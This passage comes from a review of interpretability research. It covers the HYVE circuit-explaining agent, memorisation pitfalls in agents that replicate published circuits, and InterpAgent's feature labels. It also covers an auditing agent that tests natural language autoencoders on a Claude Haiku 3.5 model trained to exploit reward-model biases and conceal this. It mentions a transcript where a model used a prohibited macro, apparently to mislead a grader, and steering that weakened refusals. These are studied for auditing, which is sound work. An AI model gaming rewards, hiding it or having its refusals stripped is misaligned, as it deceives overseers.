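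Researchers can also claim more in their reading of an explanation than they tested. For the odd-number task, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the descriptions "show the model knows even numbers are rewarded", and add in the same sentence that the model suspects a safety evaluation and is weighing both kinds of answer. Their intervention tested only the claim about the reward. The other two claims may well be true, but a reader could easily assume that the experiment had confirmed all three.

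### Keeping a record

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by recording each claim separately. For the script with the macro, they would list the prohibited macro and the false line as facts from the transcript. They would list the intention to mislead a grader as an NLA reading, with the layer and tokens it came from, and note that nobody has tested this claim on that transcript. If a later experiment supports the claim, they can add the result without changing the original reading.

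The record should also include where each hypothesis came from and when it was proposed. A researcher who reads the transcript and writes down possible explanations before opening an NLA can later check whether the NLA added anything. For answer thrashing, the record would show that the team suspected memorised answers before reading any NLA descriptions.

Researchers should also record their predictions and thresholds before each test. For the ignored tool result, they might predict that Claude will report 487 in at least half of the patched runs, and agree to reject this version of the hypothesis if it does so in fewer than a tenth. If the first attempt fails and they try another layer, they should record both attempts.

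Failed candidates matter because readers need to know how many chances a team had to find something striking. If an NLA mentions deception by mistake in 1% of its descriptions, a team that reads 200 descriptions should expect about two false mentions. A report that quotes only those two would look much stronger than it is. Reporting that the other 198 did not mention deception would correct this impression, and running the NLA on 200 similar tokens from ordinary transcripts would show how often it mentions deception by mistake.

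## Agents that propose and test hypotheses

Much of an investigation consists of small experiments, each chosen after seeing the last result. Researchers now give some of this work to *agents*, which are language models that can repeatedly run code and use tools. CHIVE uses an agent that edits prompts. Other agents examine a network's activations, propose what a component does, test the proposal by intervening on the component, and revise the proposal if the test fails.

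### How HYVE explains a circuit

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, describe an agent called HYVE, short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain. It starts with a *circuit*, the set of attention heads and MLPs responsible for a behaviour, which other methods have already located. HYVE then works out what each component does:

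1. It plans what to measure and what pattern to expect, runs Python code to inspect the component, and summarises the result in words.
2. It writes a short hypothesis about the component's role, using this summary and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs.
3. It plans an intervention, including which results would support or refute the hypothesis, then runs the experiment and gives a verdict.
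4. If the verdict is negative, it returns to step 2 with the refuted hypothesis on record. After three failures it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation.
5. Once it has examined every component, it gives each one a role tag from a fixed list and a written description, and describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

One small network outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the letters c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3. HYVE found that the first MLP's output differed in size between "x" and other letters, and hypothesised that this MLP detects "x". It planned to swap the MLP's output between the two kinds of letter, in both directions. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the MLP's output at "c" with its output for an "x" should change the network's output to 1, 1, 2/3, as if the letters had been x, x, a. Disrupting the network in general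 would be unlikely to produce exactly those numbers.

Allowing three attempts also gives false hypotheses more chances to pass. If each false hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing the test, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of three false hypotheses passes is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%.

### A benchmark with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components. Existing software had built each transformer from a short program for a task such as counting, sorting or matching. Further training had then made the transformers' parameters more like those of an ordinary network while keeping each component's role. The researchers could therefore find each component's correct role by tracing it back to the program.

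The table shows the results with four language models running HYVE. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the descriptions, giving half credit for partly correct component descriptions. The researchers kept the lower of the two scores, partly because a model may favour its own answers.

| Model running HYVE | Correct role tags | Component description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code runs without errors |
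|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The five role tags are easier to guess than they look, because they seem to divide by component type. The 72 "mappers", 33 "combiners" and 15 "indicators" add up to 120, the number of MLPs, and the 32 "aggregators" and 11 "routers" add up to 43, the number of attention heads. If the tags do divide this way, calling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time, without any experiments.

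An agent can also guess the task without understanding the circuit, because it receives examples of inputs and outputs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, received the same material as HYVE for 31 tasks but did not have to follow HYVE's stages. It described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HYVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in the other 4 it never loaded the network.

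The component descriptions are therefore the best measure of whether an agent understands the circuit, and the highest score was only 0.59.

### Where HYVE fails

Khan and colleagues conclude that HYVE goes wrong more often when testing hypotheses than when forming them. For 17 components, they rated how well each first hypothesis followed from HYVE's observation, on a scale from 0 to 2. The three strongest models averaged 1.94. They also rated, on a similar scale, whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41 and Claude 1.24.

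For one network that detects spam words, HYVE hypothesised that an MLP combined information from earlier words. It planned to test this by patching the MLP at the spam words and ablating one neuron. Either change could show that the MLP matters, but not whether it uses the earlier words. A better test would change only those earlier words and check whether the MLP's output at the spam word changed.

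GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code runs failed, so it often ended without a supported hypothesis. Many errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as giving an array the wrong shape or forgetting that a special token at the start of the input shifts every position by one.

The ratings cover few components, and a hypothesis can fit an observation perfectly and still be false. Khan and colleagues also ran the whole benchmark once without the validation stage and once without the observation stage. Removing validation lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Removing observation lowered it by 10 points for Gemini, 18 for Claude, 4 for GPT-5.4 and 2 for Qwen. By this measure, which also rewards correct guesses, observation contributes about as much as validation.

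HYVE has to give a verdict even if its code still fails after five attempts, although a crashed program is not evidence against a hypothesis. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses, a second tests them using a library of 32 interpretability methods, and a third checks the experiments. If the results are unreliable, a fourth agent instead uses an independent review by GPT-5.4 to help decide whether to revise the hypothesis or the experiment.

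### An arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a ten-component circuit that helps Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, add three numbers. Some of the components look important but have little effect when researchers intervene on them. The reference answers, which the researchers based on their own interventions, include these components.

| Model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
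|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, but it got seven of the ten components wrong in the ordinary model. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer because the answer could be read from the component's output. This mistake may matter less in the small benchmark networks, which are designed so that the components in the circuit produce the answer. Ten components are too few to rank Claude and GPT-5.4, but Gemini's result shows that a good benchmark score may not carry over to an ordinary model.

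### Replicating published circuits

Few circuits in ordinary models have a known correct explanation, so researchers often check whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as a published study. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six circuits and found several problems with the approach.

The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, examined each component separately. It could patch activations, see which tokens an attention head attended to, and use the *logit lens*, which converts an activation in the middle of the network directly into predictions of the next word. In each round it read the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose new experiments, often with prompts it had written. It averaged 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged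 whether the descriptions matched the published ones.

For comparison, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results from the same kinds of experiment and asked for an explanation straight away. This one-shot system matched the published explanations about as well as the agent did, so choosing its own experiments gave the agent no clear advantage on this measure. But only the final answer is scored, so the agent gets no credit for testing whether an explanation holds on new prompts.

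Both systems may also have memorised some of the answers. One of the six circuits was the one GPT-2 uses to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the attention heads by layer and number and gave their roles without running any experiments. This was hard to notice from its ordinary work because its output never identified the task as a familiar one, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still contained mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the paper.

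To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, Haklay and colleagues replaced part of each experimental result with noise:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

If Claude had relied only on memory, noise should have made little difference. But both systems did much worse when $\alpha$ was above 0.7, so they were using the evidence. Below that level their performance hardly changed, perhaps because they filled the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.9 of its attention, and shuffling reduces this to 0.05. At $\alpha = 0.5$, "Mary" still has 0.475, which may well be the largest or second-largest share, but at $\alpha = 0.9$ it has only 0.135.

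Claude could also make good guesses about circuits it did not seem to remember. Another of the six tracks which object is in which box, and Claude guessed an algorithm much like the published one without running any experiments. Researchers have described only a few such behaviours in detail, using a small set of standard roles, so a plausible guess has a good chance of matching the published description.

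Finally, the published answer may be incomplete. One study had called an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label has some basis, since 42% is probably far above chance and the original study covered a narrower kind of prompt. But an agent that correctly reported the head's mixed behaviour could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

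### Testing explanations by swapping components

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that does not need a published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should hardly change the model's output. They exchange the parameters in two separate steps. One exchange affects where the heads attend, and the other affects what information they copy. The distance between two heads is then

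$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where each JSD, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much one of the exchanges changes the model's next-token probabilities.

An agent's groups should contain heads that are close to each other and far from the heads in other groups. The *silhouette score* measures this for each head. If $a$ is the head's average distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. For example, distances of 0.2 and 0.4 give a score of 0.5. The table shows average scores for five of the circuits.

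| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing with "Mary", GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| The same task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but usually worse than the published groupings. Higher-scoring groupings tended to agree more closely with the published ones on four of the five circuits, but there was almost no such relationship on the Pythia circuit.

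The test assesses only how the agent groups heads, so an agent could group the right heads together, describe their role wrongly, and still get the same score as if it had described the role correctly. Two heads with little effect on the output would also look similar, even if they did different things. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs.

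### Refining feature labels

Other agents work on features instead of circuits. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which can first search for features connected with a topic. The user supplies groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages, and the agent looks for features that are more active on one group. It corrects for the number of features tested, and a language model then keeps between 0.2% and 4% of the candidates.

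A second part of the system refines the label of a chosen feature. It writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them through the network. It ranks competing labels on seven measures, including how well a language model can use a label to identify text that activates the feature. It then revises the labels based on their weakest scores.

One feature in a Gemma-2 model had the label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, all four refined labels identified informal French, which the original had missed. For another feature, a label about code and equations and one about medical research both remained competitive, and the agent reported that the feature probably represents more than one thing.

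The overall results are hard to interpret because the rate expected by chance depends on how similar the refined labels are. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando counted how often at least one of four refined labels ranked above the original. This happened for 83% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% with GPT-4o mini. If all five labels were equally good and unrelated, this would happen 80% of the time by chance. If the refined labels were nearly identical to each other, the figure would be closer to 50%. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first more often than the label from any single round of refinement.

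The comparison would be fairer if the agent chose one refined label before it is scored against the original on new text, and if the one-shot method also had five attempts. The best of five labels is likely to beat a single label even without any testing.

The agent can steer the model with a feature, but by default it doesn't use the steering results to rank labels. A refined label is therefore mainly a better description of when the feature is active. In one demonstration, the agent found a direction related to explosives and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated dangerous request and followed harmless instructions. This is the right kind of causal test, but a few prompts cannot show how specific the effect is.

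### Auditing a model with a planted flaw

An auditing agent has less to start from, because nobody tells it which component or feature to examine. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one such agent found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had trained into test models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used an auditing agent to test whether NLAs help with the harder problem of explaining why a model has many odd behaviours at once.

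The experiment used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in its *reward model*, the model that scores answers during training. Its developers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. These included liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the preferences and hide that it was doing so.

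The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original study of this flawed model. They gave it different combinations of four tools: conversation with the model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an NLA, and a search of the model's training data. It could use the tools repeatedly, then had to submit a report naming the root cause and as many odd behaviours as it could find.

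Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew of its reward model's biases as a documented phenomenon, but not if it only described the chocolate. The researchers had extended an earlier grading rule to accept evidence from the model's internals as well as from training data. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rule until Claude's grades matched theirs, then applied it to every run.

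| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding NLAs | Effect of adding SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12–15% of audits won, compared with under 3% without NLAs | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining and later stages | More audits won | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining only | No benefit, because searching alone did well | No reliable improvement |

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports success rates for audits without training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the natural language autoencoder on the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

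Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. The restricted agents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. Agents with all the data tended to assume that the flaw came from later training and searched there. For an auditor with access to the right data, a simple search may be more useful than an interpretability tool.

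NLAs helped the agent connect an odd behaviour to its root cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. The SAEs provided features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

The comparison with SAEs is complicated because the NLA began as a copy of the flawed model, which had already learned from the invented documents. Neither tool's own training text included those documents, but the NLA could mention the Oxford study from memory even if the activation did not represent it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see the result as drawing out knowledge already in the flawed model. This is useful for suggesting a root cause whether the words come from the activation or the NLA's memory, but it's weaker evidence of what the model was thinking when it added the chocolate. Giving the same NLA activations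 from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions reward models without input from the flawed model.

A success rate of 12–15% may still be useful, because a team can run several audits. If the runs are independent, ten audits would have a 72–80% chance of at least one success. But outside a test, the team wouldn't know which of the ten reports was right. They would need to test the proposed causes, for instance by changing what the model has learned about its reward and seeing whether its odd behaviours change.

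### What these studies can score

The studies take their correct answers from different places, and a high score can be misleading for different reasons.

| Source of the correct answer | Advantage | Why a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits built from known programs | The role of every component is known | The networks are small, and an agent can guess the task from examples |
| Published explanations | The circuits come from ordinary language models | The agent may remember the paper, or the paper may be incomplete |
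| Planted flaws | The agent has to investigate the whole model | The training may make the flaw unusually easy, or unusually hard, to find |

Karvonen and colleagues note that results on planted flaws can depend heavily on how researchers trained the flaw into the model, and that it is unclear whether these results apply to natural behaviours. In their own tests on natural behaviours, they found no benefit from NLAs, SAEs or activation oracles. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to find internal tools that clearly help agents learn more than they can from a model's behaviour alone.

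Tests on models with planted flaws also need to include models without them, because an agent that reported a hidden motive in every model would catch every planted one but be useless in practice. If the agent isn't told which models are flawed, researchers can measure how often it raises a false alarm.

Agents make this problem worse because they can test many ideas. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls, far more experiments than most human researchers would run by hand. But software can record every attempt, as InterpAgent does with its prompts, scores and interventions. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.
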